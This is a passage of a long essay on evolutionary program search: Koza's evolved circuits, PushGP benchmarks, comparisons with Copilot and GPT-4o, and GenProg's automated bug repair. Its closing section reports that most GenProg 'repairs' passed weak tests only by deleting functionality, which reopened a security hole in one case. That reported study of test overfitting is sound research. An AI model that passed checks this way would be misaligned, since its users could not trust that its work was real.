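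Testing would not have been the main obstacle to finding the Transformer through a search. On the fitted curves, it overtakes the LSTM at about 3 × 10^12 FLOP and is about six times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP. A search could have tested a million candidates at 10^15 FLOP each for a total of 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of the budget in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction for 2023. The Transformer doesn't always do better in small tests, though. Sanderson and colleagues cite earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale, and the scale-dependent inventions they tested made their own small models perform worse.

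Proposing a Transformer would have been harder. Turning an LSTM into one means removing the running memory, relying on attention alone to carry information between words, and adding position encoding to replace the word order that the memory had supplied. A program with only some of these changes may score worse than the original LSTM, and selection would then discard it. The retro Transformer suggests the same problem, since parts that work well together can look bad when tested one at a time. Researchers had been adding attention to networks with a running memory since 2014, so at least one halfway stage was useful. But a search that counted only FLOP would not have rewarded one of the main advantages of going further, which was that Transformers keep many processors busy at once.

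Chen and colleagues' results are more encouraging for automated search. One of their changes to a standard Transformer only normalizes the numbers passing between blocks of layers and adds back the output of an earlier block, yet it improved the slope, with a gain of 1.25 at 10^20 FLOP. A search could find such a small edit by chance, but the fitness function would have to train each candidate at several sizes and compare the slopes to detect the improvement. Cheaper computation would allow more of these tests and make the gains larger and easier to see. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, which would be hard to overlook.

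## Koza's evolved circuits and controllers

By 1998, when the Extropians hoped evolution would supply the missing software for AI, John Koza's group at Stanford University had already bred programs that designed electrical circuits. Koza, whom many regard as the inventor of genetic programming, had been running it on larger and larger computers since 1987. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010), he argued that his results had improved along with the computers, broadly in line with Moore's law. His records are therefore a good way to check how much evolution gains from more computing power.

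### How a run works

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In a 1948 essay, Alan Turing listed three ways to find an intelligent program: a search by logic, a "cultural search" that draws on stored knowledge, and a "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes, with survival as the test. Turing did not imagine a population of candidates or any counterpart of sexual reproduction. John Holland's genetic algorithm, described in his 1975 book, bred a population of fixed-length character strings, each encoding a possible solution. Genetic programming instead breeds programs, which can vary in size and shape.

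Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, represent each program as a tree. The tree for *x* + 1 has a plus sign at the top and two branches, one ending in *x* and the other in 1. Before a run, the user has to supply a terminal set (the inputs and constants that can end a branch), a function set (the operations that can join branches), a fitness function, settings such as the size of the population, and a rule for when to stop. The computer then does the following:

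1. It creates the first generation by choosing functions and terminals at random until every branch ends in a terminal.
2. It runs every program and scores it with the fitness function.
3. It selects parents at random, giving programs with better scores a higher chance. Even the worst program has some chance of selection.
4. It makes the next generation. Crossover, which swaps a branch of one parent with a branch of another, typically produces about 90 per cent of the new programs. Most of the rest are unchanged copies, and about 1 per cent are mutants, in which a new random branch replaces an old one.
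5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until a program is good enough or time runs out, and returns the best program it has found.

Swapping whole branches always leaves a program that can run, which would rarely be true of swapping random lines of ordinary code.

Koza and Poli illustrate this with a run that searches for a formula equal to *x*² + *x* + 1 for *x* between −1 and 1. The score is the area between a program's curve and the target curve, so zero is perfect. The first generation has only four programs, equivalent to *x* + 1 (score 0.67), *x*² + 1 (1), 2 (about 1.7) and *x* (2.67).

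The two best programs, (*x* + 1) − 0 and 1 + (*x* × *x*), become parents. Crossover happens to swap the branch *x* + 1 in the first parent with a single *x* in the second. One offspring is *x* − 0, which is worse than either parent. The other is 1 + ((*x* + 1) × *x*), which equals *x*² + *x* + 1, so its score is zero and the run stops.

This result didn't take much luck, because each parent has five points where crossover can cut, and 7 of the 25 possible swaps produce the target. The problem is easy because the parents already contain all the necessary parts. Real runs use thousands or millions of programs over many generations.

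### Reinventing a filter from 1917

A low-pass filter is a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. Stereos use one to send only the bass to the woofer. In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues set out to evolve a low-pass filter that passes everything below 1,000 hertz and blocks everything above 2,000.

A circuit contains loops, so it can't be a tree. The group therefore evolved programs for building circuits. Every program started from the same embryo, a signal source and a few fixed parts joined by wires that the program could modify. Some functions turned a wire into a capacitor or an inductor. Others changed the layout, for instance by copying a component in series or in parallel. Separate branches calculated each component's value.

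To score a circuit, a simulator called SPICE calculated its output at 101 frequencies between 1 and 100,000 hertz. The ideal output was 1 volt below 1,000 hertz, where the circuit should pass the signal, and 0 volts above 2,000 hertz, where it should block it. Frequencies in between did not count. The score was the sum of the differences from the ideal, in volts, with unacceptable errors multiplied by 10. Errors of up to 30 thousandths of a volt were acceptable below 1,000 hertz, but only one thousandth was acceptable above 2,000. Circuits that SPICE could not simulate, which included most of the first generation, received a penalty score of 100 million.

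The population was 640,000 programs, divided equally among 64 processors. In each generation, every processor sent some of its better programs to its four neighbours.

The best circuit in the first generation had a single working part, a capacitor connecting the signal to ground. High frequencies pass through a capacitor more easily than low ones, so this one drained off some of the unwanted signal. By generation 32, after about 21 million circuits, the best one was a ladder with seven rungs. Each rung had an inductor in the signal's path, which impedes high frequencies, and a capacitor to ground. The circuit met the requirements at all 101 frequencies. It also infringed a patent that George Campbell of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company obtained in 1917.

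Koza found that other successful runs also began with very few working parts. A random circuit is extremely unlikely to have four useful parts, because all four would need the right connections and compatible values. A ladder is a good target for evolution because one rung helps a little and each further rung can help more. The intermediate designs between an LSTM and a Transformer may not have offered this gradual improvement.

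The method worked on other circuits with few changes. For a high-pass filter, which blocks low frequencies, the group changed only the fitness function. After 27 generations they had a ladder with the capacitors and inductors swapped, which is the standard design. Another run produced a circuit for steering a robot to any of 72 destinations. Its total travel time was 1.541 hours, compared with a best possible time of 1.518. The robot moved at constant speed and could not turn sharply, so the fastest way to reach some nearby destinations was to veer away first. The circuit used this maneuver even though the fitness function contained no information about it.

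In two groups of tests, Koza and others tried to evolve designs that matched the function of six patented circuits and six patented lens systems. Only one result in each group infringed the patent it was meant to match. The rest either used the inventor's principle in a different arrangement or solved the problem another way. A fitness function specifies what a device should do, and many designs can usually do it. *Genetic Programming as a Darwinian Invention Machine* also required that a new design not share the key characteristics of known ones.

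### What counts as human-competitive

Koza called a result "human-competitive" if it met any one of eight criteria. By 2010 he knew of 76 such results from genetic programming, his own and other people's. Thirty-one involved patents, and 29 of those matched an existing invention or infringed its patent.

Since 2004, the annual Humies prize has applied the same criteria to results from any kind of evolutionary computation. *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014) counts how many of the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013 met each criterion. Most met several.

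| Criterion | Winners |
|---|---|
| It is a past patented invention, improves on one, or could receive a patent today | 10 |
| It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new | 20 |
| It equals or beats a result in an archive maintained by recognized experts | 8 |
| It is publishable as a new scientific result in its own right | 29 |
| It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem | 25 |
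| It equals or beats a result that was an achievement when first discovered | 25 |
| It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty | 26 |
| It wins or holds its own in a contest with people or human-written programs | 9 |

These criteria are broad. Several compare a program with what people could do in the past, so a filter design can qualify 79 years after Campbell's patent. "Holds its own" is also a generous standard, since Koza's list includes a simulated soccer team that finished in the middle of the field. None of the criteria takes into account how much a result cost or how many attempts failed.

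Some of the results were better than anything people had produced. In 1996 Koza's group evolved a rule that lets a row of simple cells, each responding only to the cells near it, determine which of two states most of them started in. It beat every rule that people had written and, according to Salon's *Software that writes software* (1999), remained the best in the world for about a year, until another evolutionary method produced a better one. In 2008 Spector and colleagues evolved certain algebraic expressions that mathematicians had sought for decades. Evolution was a large algorithmic advance on that problem, because every earlier method had been worse by several orders of magnitude, either in the time it took or in the length of its answers.

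### Five computers and 28 results

Koza's case for Moore's law is based on five computer systems that his group used between 1987 and 2002. He measured their power in clock cycles per day and classified their results by how substantial he thought they were.

| System | Years | Quadrillions of cycles a day | Human-competitive results | Most substantial results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | 0 | toy problems |
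| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 2 | results unrelated to patents |
| 64 PowerPC processors | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 12 | matches for 20th-century patents |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 2 | circuits complete with physical layout |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 30 | 12 | matches for 21st-century patents |

The last system was 13,900 times as fast as the first. Koza added a further step for a 28.8-day run on the largest machine, where runs usually took 3.4 days. That run produced two inventions, for which the group received a US patent in 2005. Both concerned controllers, which compare a measurement, such as the temperature of a furnace, with the desired value and adjust the machine to reduce the error. A common type combines the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. One invention was a better set of rules for weighting these three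 terms. The other was a group of controllers of a different type that outperformed the common type when it used the standard rules.

Koza put the total increase in computation at 130,660-fold with the long run included. That appears slightly too high, since 28.8 days is only 8.5 times as long as 3.4 days, which would make the total about 118,000-fold.

Moore's law explains only part of this growth. The LISP machine ran at about 25 million cycles a second and each Pentium at about 350 million, so each processor was only 14 times as fast. The remaining factor of 1,000 came from using more processors. Cheaper chips helped make that affordable, but Koza doesn't give the prices of his machines. If computation per dollar doubled every 18 months, as he assumed for his forecasts, it grew about 400-fold between 1987 and 2000, and higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 35. This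 division is rough because, as Koza noted, the useful work done per cycle differs greatly between machines.

The number of results doesn't follow computing power closely either. The 1,000 Pentiums had 68 times the power of the 64 PowerPC processors but produced the same number of results, though in two years instead of five. Koza's argument therefore depends on the results having become more impressive. A patent's date is a poor measure of that, because a circuit from 2001 may be easier to design than one from 1934. The kinds of tests the group could run are better evidence. Simulators used most of the computer time. On the PowerPC machine, the group mainly evolved circuits that it could test one frequency at a time, while on the later machines it could also evolve many circuits whose behaviour it had to simulate moment by moment.

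Koza's methods also improved over the same period. In the 1990s, his group added reusable subroutines and began growing circuits from an embryo. The table therefore mixes the effects of better hardware and better methods, as does Moravec's list of computer vision milestones.

### Exponential hardware and steady results

If Koza was right that each new kind of result needed about ten times as much computation as the last, exponential growth in hardware would produce new kinds of results at a constant rate. Computation per dollar grows tenfold in five years if it doubles every 18 months, and in 6.6 years if it doubles every two years. A fixed budget would therefore allow one such step every five to seven years. Koza's group managed five steps in about 15 years, or one every three years, but only because it also bought more processors and ran them for longer.

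Evolution of this kind benefits from better hardware but doesn't improve faster than hardware does, as Koza's own forecast shows. In 2010 he noted that matching the 21st-century patents had taken runs of 80 hours, or about 10^17 cycles. If computer capacity kept doubling every 18 months, the same run would take 48 minutes a decade later. (He gave 48 seconds for the decade after that, but another hundredfold improvement would make it 29 seconds.) With a two-year doubling time, the run would still take two and a half hours after ten years. Koza kept the number of cycles at 10^17, so all of the expected gain comes from hardware rather than better algorithms.

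This is less discouraging than it sounds for two reasons. The steps may not be equally valuable, and a patentable invention is surely worth more than a solved toy problem. Genetic programming also uses parallel computers well, because each processor can test its own candidates without waiting for the others, while linear programming solvers gain much less from extra processors.

Koza expected "an increasing flow" of human-competitive results as computers improved, but the number of Humies winners fell from 14 in the prize's first two years to 6 in 2012 and 2013. This is weak evidence, because the judges may have given fewer awards. David Andre, who worked with Koza on the circuits, predicted in Salon in 1999 that within five to ten years there would be many more examples of genetic programming helping to design products that people use and buy. Only three of the 42 Humies winners came wholly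 or partly from industry. Companies have little reason to enter academic competitions, but three is still fewer than one would expect if evolution had become a standard tool for engineers.

### How much people supplied

Koza and colleagues wrote that they had used no significant knowledge of electrical engineering to evolve the low-pass filter. They gave their program neither Kirchhoff's laws, which govern currents and voltages, nor the mathematics that engineers use to design filters. But every circuit's score came from SPICE, a 217,000-line program that other people had written to apply such laws. The group also chose the embryo, decided that the filter should contain only inductors and capacitors, and set the acceptable errors.

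Their claim is fair if "knowledge" means knowing how to design a filter. SPICE can predict what a given circuit will do, but it can't propose a better one. The same simulator worked for many different circuits, so each new problem required little extra work. Engineers in this field had already built an accurate automatic test for almost any design, which evolution could use. The conditions in which Koza expected genetic programming to do well included a clear objective, good simulators and a willingness to accept approximate solutions. The Extropians' plan to evolve a mind had neither a clear objective nor good simulators.

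Koza had also argued that a good method should have a high ratio of artificial to human intelligence, producing a lot from little human input. Kannappan and colleagues rejected this as a guide to promising problems. Many Humies winners had combined evolution with expert knowledge, for example by using the working parts of a faulty program to repair the rest. Kannappan's group preferred to ask how much the machine adds to what people already know. Even a small addition can be valuable, such as a chip design that fits in 1 or 2 per cent more transistors.

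Their evidence is limited because they studied only winners. The failed projects may have used just as much expert knowledge, so the study can't show that such knowledge improves the chance of success. Two of them had also won eight of the prizes between them, and one had been a judge. But if they are right, evolution works best as an addition to human expertise, so it is less suited to replacing the scarce programmers the Extropians hoped to do without.

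The winners also provide little evidence about ordinary software. Kannappan and colleagues classed 20 of the 42 as design problems, a broad category that includes antennas, circuits and game strategies. They classed only four as programming. One of these produced quantum algorithms, one produced programs for testing microprocessors, and the other two repaired human-written software.

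## Evolving ordinary programs from examples

Ordinary software repeats steps, chooses between cases and handles text, which few of the Humies winners did. To test whether evolution could write such code, Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector published a suite of 29 problems in 2015, and Helmuth and Peter Kelly added 25 more in 2021. The first suite draws on introductory textbooks and programming contests, and the second on coding websites and university homework. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) compares the first suite's difficulty to the skill of an average beginning programmer.

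One problem in the second suite, Spin Words, requires a program that reverses every word of five or more letters in a line of text, so that "a helpful dog" becomes "a lufpleh dog". A programmer could write it in one or two lines of Python. Evolution works only from examples of inputs with their correct outputs, usually 200, with no description of the task. A run succeeds if it produces a program that is right on all of these and on a set of new examples, typically 1,000 or 2,000. Researchers usually make 100 runs on each problem and report how many succeed.

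### PushGP and lexicase selection

PushGP, the system with the best results on these problems, evolves programs in Push, a language designed for that purpose. A Push program is a sequence of instructions that take their inputs from stacks, or piles of data, and put their results back on them. Each type of data, such as numbers or text, has its own stack. If there are too few inputs for an instruction, it does nothing, so a random change seldom stops a program from running. The program's own instructions are also stored on a stack, where other instructions can copy or repeat them to make loops.

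Koza's circuit runs added up a design's errors over all the tests. PushGP now usually chooses parents by lexicase selection instead. To choose each parent, the computer puts the examples in a random order. It keeps only the programs that do best on the first example, then only those of them that do best on the second, and continues until one program is left.

Suppose program A has errors of 0, 10 and 10 on three examples, and program B has an error of 5 on each. B has the lower total, 15 against 20, so a method that adds up errors ranks B higher. Lexicase selection picks A whenever the example A gets right comes first in the random order, which happens a third of the time. This keeps specialists like A in the population, and one of them may contain a part that is useful to the others.

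A refinement called down-sampling tests each generation on a random share of the examples. Using a quarter of them allows four times as many generations with the same amount of computation. *A Comparison of Large Language Models and Genetic Programming for Program Synthesis* (Sobania, Petke and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates from earlier work. In those results, this algorithmic improvement raised the number of problems that PushGP solved at least once from 22 to 25 in the first suite and from 13 to 17 in the second. On Fizz Buzz, which replaces multiples of 3 and 5 with words, successful runs rose from 25 to 74 in 100.

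Evolution can write loops, conditions and string handling, but only in very short programs and often by luck. It solved 17 problems in the second suite, but seven of those were solved in five or fewer of 100 runs. Every run failed on Spin Words. Each run can test over a million programs, and some take days.

### Why slightly longer programs are much harder to find

To measure how quickly the search gets harder, Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, evolved programs that sort a list of numbers. In the easy version, one instruction compared two numbers and swapped them if they were in the wrong order, and another made a complete loop, so three statements were enough to sort a list. In the hard version, programs had to build their loops and swaps from simpler instructions, and the same sorting method took 12 statements. The program was four times as long,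 but evolution needed 144 times as many generations.

Stimpson also generated programs at random to measure the density of solutions, *D*, which is the share of possible programs that work. As he gave the programs more variables, *D* fell, and the median number of generations grew roughly in proportion to 1/√*D*. Each generation had 20 programs, so we can estimate how many programs evolution tested. We can then compare this with random guessing, which has an even chance of success after about 0.69/*D* attempts.

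| Version | Variables | Density of solutions | Median generations | Programs tested by evolution | Programs tested by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 1.3 × 10^(−3) | 242 | 4,800 | 530 |
| Easy | 20 | 2.1 × 10^(−6) | 10,580 | 212,000 | 330,000 |
| Hard | 2 | 3.2 × 10^(−8) | 34,934 | 700,000 | 21 million |

Evolution tested nine times as many programs as guessing would have on the easiest problem, but only one-thirtieth as many on the hardest. Selection therefore helps more as solutions become rarer, but the work still grows very quickly. If each additional statement a solution needs makes working programs ten times rarer, then by Stimpson's rule evolution needs 3.2 times as many generations for each added statement. If computer speed doubles every two years, computers will be a thousand times faster in 20 years. That would allow evolution to find solutions only six statements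 longer, compared with three for random guessing.

Solutions become rare when many parts of a program have to be right at the same time, not because of length itself. When Stimpson let the sorting programs grow from 3 to 20 statements, the density of solutions rose, because a working program had room for surplus statements. In a second experiment, with tree-shaped programs, longer ones worked less often, though. Stimpson found that if *n* parts can improve independently, the number of generations grows only as *n* ln *n*, so going from 10 parts to 100 takes about 20 times as many generations. Koza's filter was closer to this easier case, since each rung of the ladder could improve the score.

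Sorting also makes partial progress easy to score, because a half-sorted list is measurably better than an unsorted one. Scores on Spin Words guide the search less. A program that returns its input unchanged is right whenever all the words are short, and one that reverses the whole line is right whenever the input is a single long word. Neither helps much towards the real solution, which has to split the text into words, measure each one, reverse the long ones and join the words up again. A program that does three of these steps may score worse than one that returns its input unchanged.

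Even a useful change may not affect the score. In the essay *Jaws 30* (2023), Langdon attributes this to the loss of information during computation. Suppose a program adds up some numbers and then checks whether the total is over 100. A mutation that raises the total from 40 to 60 leaves the answer at "no". The more calculations there are between a change and the output, the more likely it is that one of them will hide the change. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) reports that in very large trees the loss can be complete, so that a branch gives the same output whatever its inputs are. Selection can't tell good changes from bad ones there. Langdon suggests building large programs out of many well-connected shallow ones, so that most changes have a visible effect.

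He also argues that a random change doesn't usually wreck a program, contrary to common belief. Mutated code that compiles often runs and gives an answer. This helps people who edit existing software more than it helps a search from scratch, because some of the harmless changes have no effect.

Evolved programs also tend to grow without getting better, which researchers call bloat. Useless code takes time to run and absorbs mutations that might have improved the program elsewhere. For Fizz Buzz, Sobania and colleagues found that Python programs from another evolutionary system had a median length of about 30 lines, compared with about 9 for a language model's. PushGP can trim a finished program automatically, and *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) notes that trimmed programs are more likely to work on new inputs. Langdon points out that people write bloated programs too, which was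 Wirth's complaint.

### Yampolskiy's challenge

In 2018 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy asked why we do not evolve software. He had searched the literature for a nontrivial program that evolution had produced from scratch without human help, and found none. By "nontrivial" he meant a program that would take an average experienced programmer at least an hour to write. He classified Koza's human-competitive results as optimization, and cited a review that found at most two nested loops in evolved programs.

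Yampolskiy's main example of exaggeration was *AI Programmer* (Becker and Gottschlich, 2017), which described a system that could generate "full software programs" in a language with only eight instructions. He noted that the system took 5,700 generations to print "hi" and about six million to print "I love all humans". He conceded that it might be unfair to single out an unreviewed preprint, but thought it typical of the field. The example looks even weaker because the fitness function compared each character of the output with the target text. The user had therefore already supplied the text the program was supposed to print, and each character earned credit separately.

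Yampolskiy considered several explanations, including poor fitness functions and mistakes by researchers. He concluded that the search takes too much computation, because the space of possible programs is enormous and has few gradual paths through it. He expected genetic programming to be a product of general AI rather than its cause, since an intelligent machine could serve as the fitness function. But he left open the possibility that evolving neural networks would lead to general intelligence. He challenged the field to prove him wrong by evolving a nontrivial program.

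The benchmark results don't meet that challenge, since an experienced programmer could write most of these programs in minutes. A better answer is that an hour of a programmer's time is the wrong measure. Langdon considers evolved quantum circuits among the most encouraging results, because people find quantum computing notoriously difficult. Such a circuit can be short and still take an expert much longer than an hour to find. It is debatable whether evolving these circuits counts as writing software or as optimization, but it does little to replace programmers who write ordinary code.

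On ordinary software, Langdon largely agrees with the criticism, though he was not replying to Yampolskiy. He calculates that computing power grew a million-fold in the 30 years after Koza's book, yet he still asks, "Are we evolving small things?" He thinks researchers need to return to the problem of scale. He also notes that few people besides Koza have worked on evolving loops and recursion, so neglect may explain part of the failure.

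### Comparisons with language models

Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021), in *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, first compared genetic programming with a language model on these suites. They gave GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant, a written description of each problem and allowed it ten attempts. Copilot solved 24 of the 29 problems in the first suite and 15 of the 25 in the second. Each of the two main kinds of genetic programming had solved 25 in the first suite, and all kinds together had solved 17 in the second. The comparison favoured genetic programming because a problem counted as solved if a single run in any published paper had succeeded.

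In June 2023, Sobania and colleagues repeated the test with 100 suggestions from Copilot for each problem. Copilot solved 26 problems in the first set and 20 in the second, while PushGP with down-sampling had solved 25 and 17. Although these totals are close, Copilot had the higher success rate on 36 of the 54 problems and PushGP on 14. Neither solved the other four. On Spin Words, 96 of Copilot's 100 suggestions were correct.

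Copilot may have seen some of the answers during training. When the researchers typed only "Given a number of cents", the opening words of one problem, it continued with a similar description and a matching program. But prior exposure can't explain all of its correct programs, because it also wrote some for problems the researchers had altered.

Copilot also had the advantage of a written description. In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o only the same kind of examples as PushGP. They also tested GPT-4o with the description alone and with both. The table gives the number of successes in 100 attempts, except in the last row, which counts the problems in the second suite that each method solved at least once.

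| Problem | PushGP, examples | GPT-4o, examples | GPT-4o, description | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin Words | 0 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Fizz Buzz | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Middle Character | 75 | 9 | 100 | 99 |
| Fuel Cost | 56 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Coin Sums | 17 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Problems solved, of 25 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 18 |

With examples alone, PushGP solved slightly more problems than GPT-4o. It also solved five that GPT-4o did not solve with any prompt, though it solved four of these in at most three runs out of 100 each. Hernandez and colleagues concluded there was no clear winner.

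That conclusion gives evolution too much credit. Copilot had already solved three of those five problems in 2023, one of them 82 times out of 100. It had also solved two that GPT-4o and PushGP both missed, with success rates of 67 and 79 per cent. GPT-4o's failures on these problems may therefore be due more to the prompts or the way its programs were checked than to the difficulty of the tasks. Between them, the two language models solved 23 of the 25 problems, and PushGP solved the remaining two only rarely. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models are much better at programming.

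On Spin Words, about half of the programs that GPT-4o proposed from examples alone worked, while PushGP found no working program in 100 runs that could test up to 120 million programs. This suggests that language models do so well because training on human code greatly raises what Stimpson calls the density of solutions among the programs they propose. Evolution starts with no information about which programs are plausible.

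Acquiring that knowledge takes a lot of computation. Hernandez and colleagues put the training of GPT-3, an ancestor of Copilot's model, at over 10^23 FLOP. A PushGP run that lasts a day at ten billion operations a second uses about 10^15, so the same computation would be enough for 100 million such runs. They recommend comparing the two methods with equal computation, but left that test for later. If working programs become ten times rarer with each statement, as supposed above, 100 million times more computation would let PushGP find programs about 16 statements longer. A language model's developers also train it only once, while evolution starts again with every problem.

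### Where evolution still has an advantage

Evolution remains useful when people have plenty of data but can't describe the program they want. Sobania and colleagues give the example of finding a program that fits measurements from a scientific experiment. But in everyday programming, writing 200 examples by hand can take longer than writing the program, and generating them automatically usually requires a program that already solves the problem. With 50 examples instead of 200, PushGP solved 14 problems instead of 17, while GPT-4o solved as many as before if it also had the description.

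Language models are getting better at working from examples, too. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, so a system has to judge which is most likely. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses a language model to do this and chooses new inputs whose outputs would help rule out the wrong candidates. For most of the models tested, this was more accurate than using the language model alone, by up to 22 percentage points.

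Evolution also gives users more control over which instructions a program can use. This helps with specialized languages that have too little published code to train a language model well. It also lets users leave out dangerous instructions. One of Copilot's solutions, for example, passed its input to a Python function that runs any code it receives, which could have let an attacker run malicious code.

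Sobania and colleagues also say that evolution produces more original solutions. In their sample, 96 per cent of the evolved programs differed in structure from one another, compared with 28 per cent of Copilot's. Bloat probably explains some of the difference, since two programs that use the same method count as different if they contain different useless code.

They think evolution would be better used to improve the programs that language models write. Most of Copilot's correct programs for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers took over 10 seconds to finish the tests, and some took over 30. Evolution would start with one of these working programs, and the fitness function would only have to check that each variant still gives the right answers and measure how long it takes.

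## Evolutionary repair and speed-up of existing software

Correct programs often run far more slowly than the hardware allows. Charles Leiserson and colleagues at MIT gave an example in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), a paper about how computers can keep getting faster once transistors stop shrinking. They started with a four-line Python calculation that multiplies two matrices, or large tables of numbers. In *Paper notes*, Mytton reports that rewriting it in C made it 47 times faster, and that also adapting it to the processor made it 62,806 times faster in total. If hardware speed doubles every two years, the same gain from hardware would take 32 years.

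Tao Schardl, who co-wrote the paper, went through the steps for a similar test in a lecture, *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023). Each matrix was 4,096 by 4,096.

| Version | Running time, seconds | Gain over the previous version | Gain over Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 |
| C with the loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 |
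| The same, with the compiler's optimizations switched on | 55 | 3.3 | 385 |
| The same, fitted to the processor | 0.4 | 138 | 53,292 |

The order of the loops matters because a processor fetches adjacent numbers from memory in blocks, and a good order uses the whole block before fetching another. The last row combines several changes, including dividing the work among the processor's cores and using instructions that multiply several numbers at once. The final version ran at about 42 per cent of the processor's peak speed, so it could have become at most 2.4 times faster on that processor.

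Every version performs the same 137 billion multiplications and additions, so there was no algorithmic progress as measured in FLOP. But the user's wait, which is what Wirth's adage was about, fell from nearly six hours to less than a second.

Few programs can be sped up this much. Matrix multiplication is one simple operation repeated billions of times, and most people who need it call a library that specialists have already tuned. In everyday software, the waste is spread over many layers of code. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, a news article about the paper, describes how programmers save time by adapting a general program to a narrow job. Someone who needs a program to recognize "yes" and "no" might adapt one that recognizes thousands of words. If each layer is 80 per cent as efficient as a custom solution, 20 layers make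 the program 87 times slower than it could be (the article rounds this to 100). Perfecting one layer would make it only 1.25 times faster.

### Starting from code that works

Engineers who can do this kind of tuning are scarce, so some researchers have tried to automate it with genetic improvement, which applies genetic programming to existing software. The search starts from a human-written program and produces edited versions of it. The fitness function is usually based on the program's test suite, the automatic checks that developers run to catch mistakes. If the aim is speed, it also measures running time. *Assured LLM-Based Software Engineering* (2024) lists power consumption, memory use and graphics among the other things researchers have improved this way.

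Genetic improvement makes crude edits to existing code. According to *Towards Objective-Tailored Genetic Improvement Through Large Language Models* (2023), much of the research uses the same three: copying code from elsewhere in the program, deleting code, and swapping two pieces of code. The search is still much easier than evolving a program from nothing, as PushGP does, because nearly all the statements are already in place and one or two edits may be enough.

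### GenProg and the $8 repair

The three edits come from GenProg, a system for repairing bugs. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tested it on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests.

Each candidate in GenProg's population is a patch, or a short list of edits. To decide where to edit, GenProg looks at which statements run during which tests. A statement that runs only in tests that fail because of the bug gets a weight of 1, one that also runs in passing tests gets 0.1, and one that no test reaches gets 0. GenProg picks a statement at random according to these weights, then deletes it, replaces it or inserts another statement before it. The new statement always comes from the same program, on the theory that programs contain the seeds of their own repairs. (By 2012 the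 group had dropped swapping, which had been up to ten times less successful than the other edits.)

GenProg scores a patch by the number of tests the patched program passes, counting tests that originally failed double. Running thousands of tests on every candidate would take too long, so GenProg runs each one on a sample of the tests and runs the full suite only on the patches that score best.

The group ran ten searches for each bug, each with 40 patches per generation and at most ten generations. That is at most about 4,000 candidates per bug, compared with up to 120 million in a PushGP run. The group reported that GenProg repaired 55 of the 105 bugs. Renting the computers cost $403, or $7.32 per repair, including the failed searches. For comparison, an online backup company had paid outside programmers an average of $17 for each nontrivial fix.

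Le Goues and colleagues warned that developers would still have to inspect the patches. They had compared only two patches with human repairs in detail, and left a study of patch quality for later.

### Patches that deleted the problem

Three years later, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 bugs. The experiment had therefore cost about $200 per correctly repaired bug, not counting the time someone would need to find the correct patches among the 414 that GenProg reported.

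Most of the patches did not give the right outputs on the tests GenProg had used, and for 37 of the 55 bugs, no reported patch did. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not that the image was right. For the PHP language, the patched version of PHP also ran the script that checked the results, so a patch that broke PHP badly enough to crash the script could count as a success.

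That left 110 patches that passed the tests, which Qi and colleagues called "plausible". Of these, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, or as making part of the program stop early. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the test pass. One patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress any non-empty file. Another removed a faulty safety check from libtiff, which reopened an old security hole that let attackers run their own code.

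Qi and colleagues then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It found new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added a test for each of those bugs, it found no patches.

There are two likely reasons. First, most of the correct patches were missing from the set GenProg could search. A later repair system's set included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg's included them for only three of those 20. Second, the score gave the search almost no guidance. Most of the bugs caused just one test to fail, so a patch either made that test pass or scored no better than the original program. Evolution does little better than random search in such cases, and a version of GenProg that searched at random reportedly found patches faster.

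Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with GenProg's 18 and 2. Kali's 3 included both bugs that GenProg repaired correctly.

The benchmark is partly to blame. In 36 of the 105 cases there was no bug. The developers had deliberately changed what the program did, and no repair system could be expected to guess a new feature from one failing test. The libtiff developers had apparently written the weak tests themselves, but the tests were good enough for them because people who write a patch already know what the program is for.

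### What the field did about weak tests

Researchers call this failure overfitting, meaning that the search finds a program that passes the given tests but doesn't do what they were meant to check. More computing power can make overfitting worse, because a longer search has more chances to find such a program. It would not have solved GenProg's problem either, since GenProg could not generate most of the correct patches.

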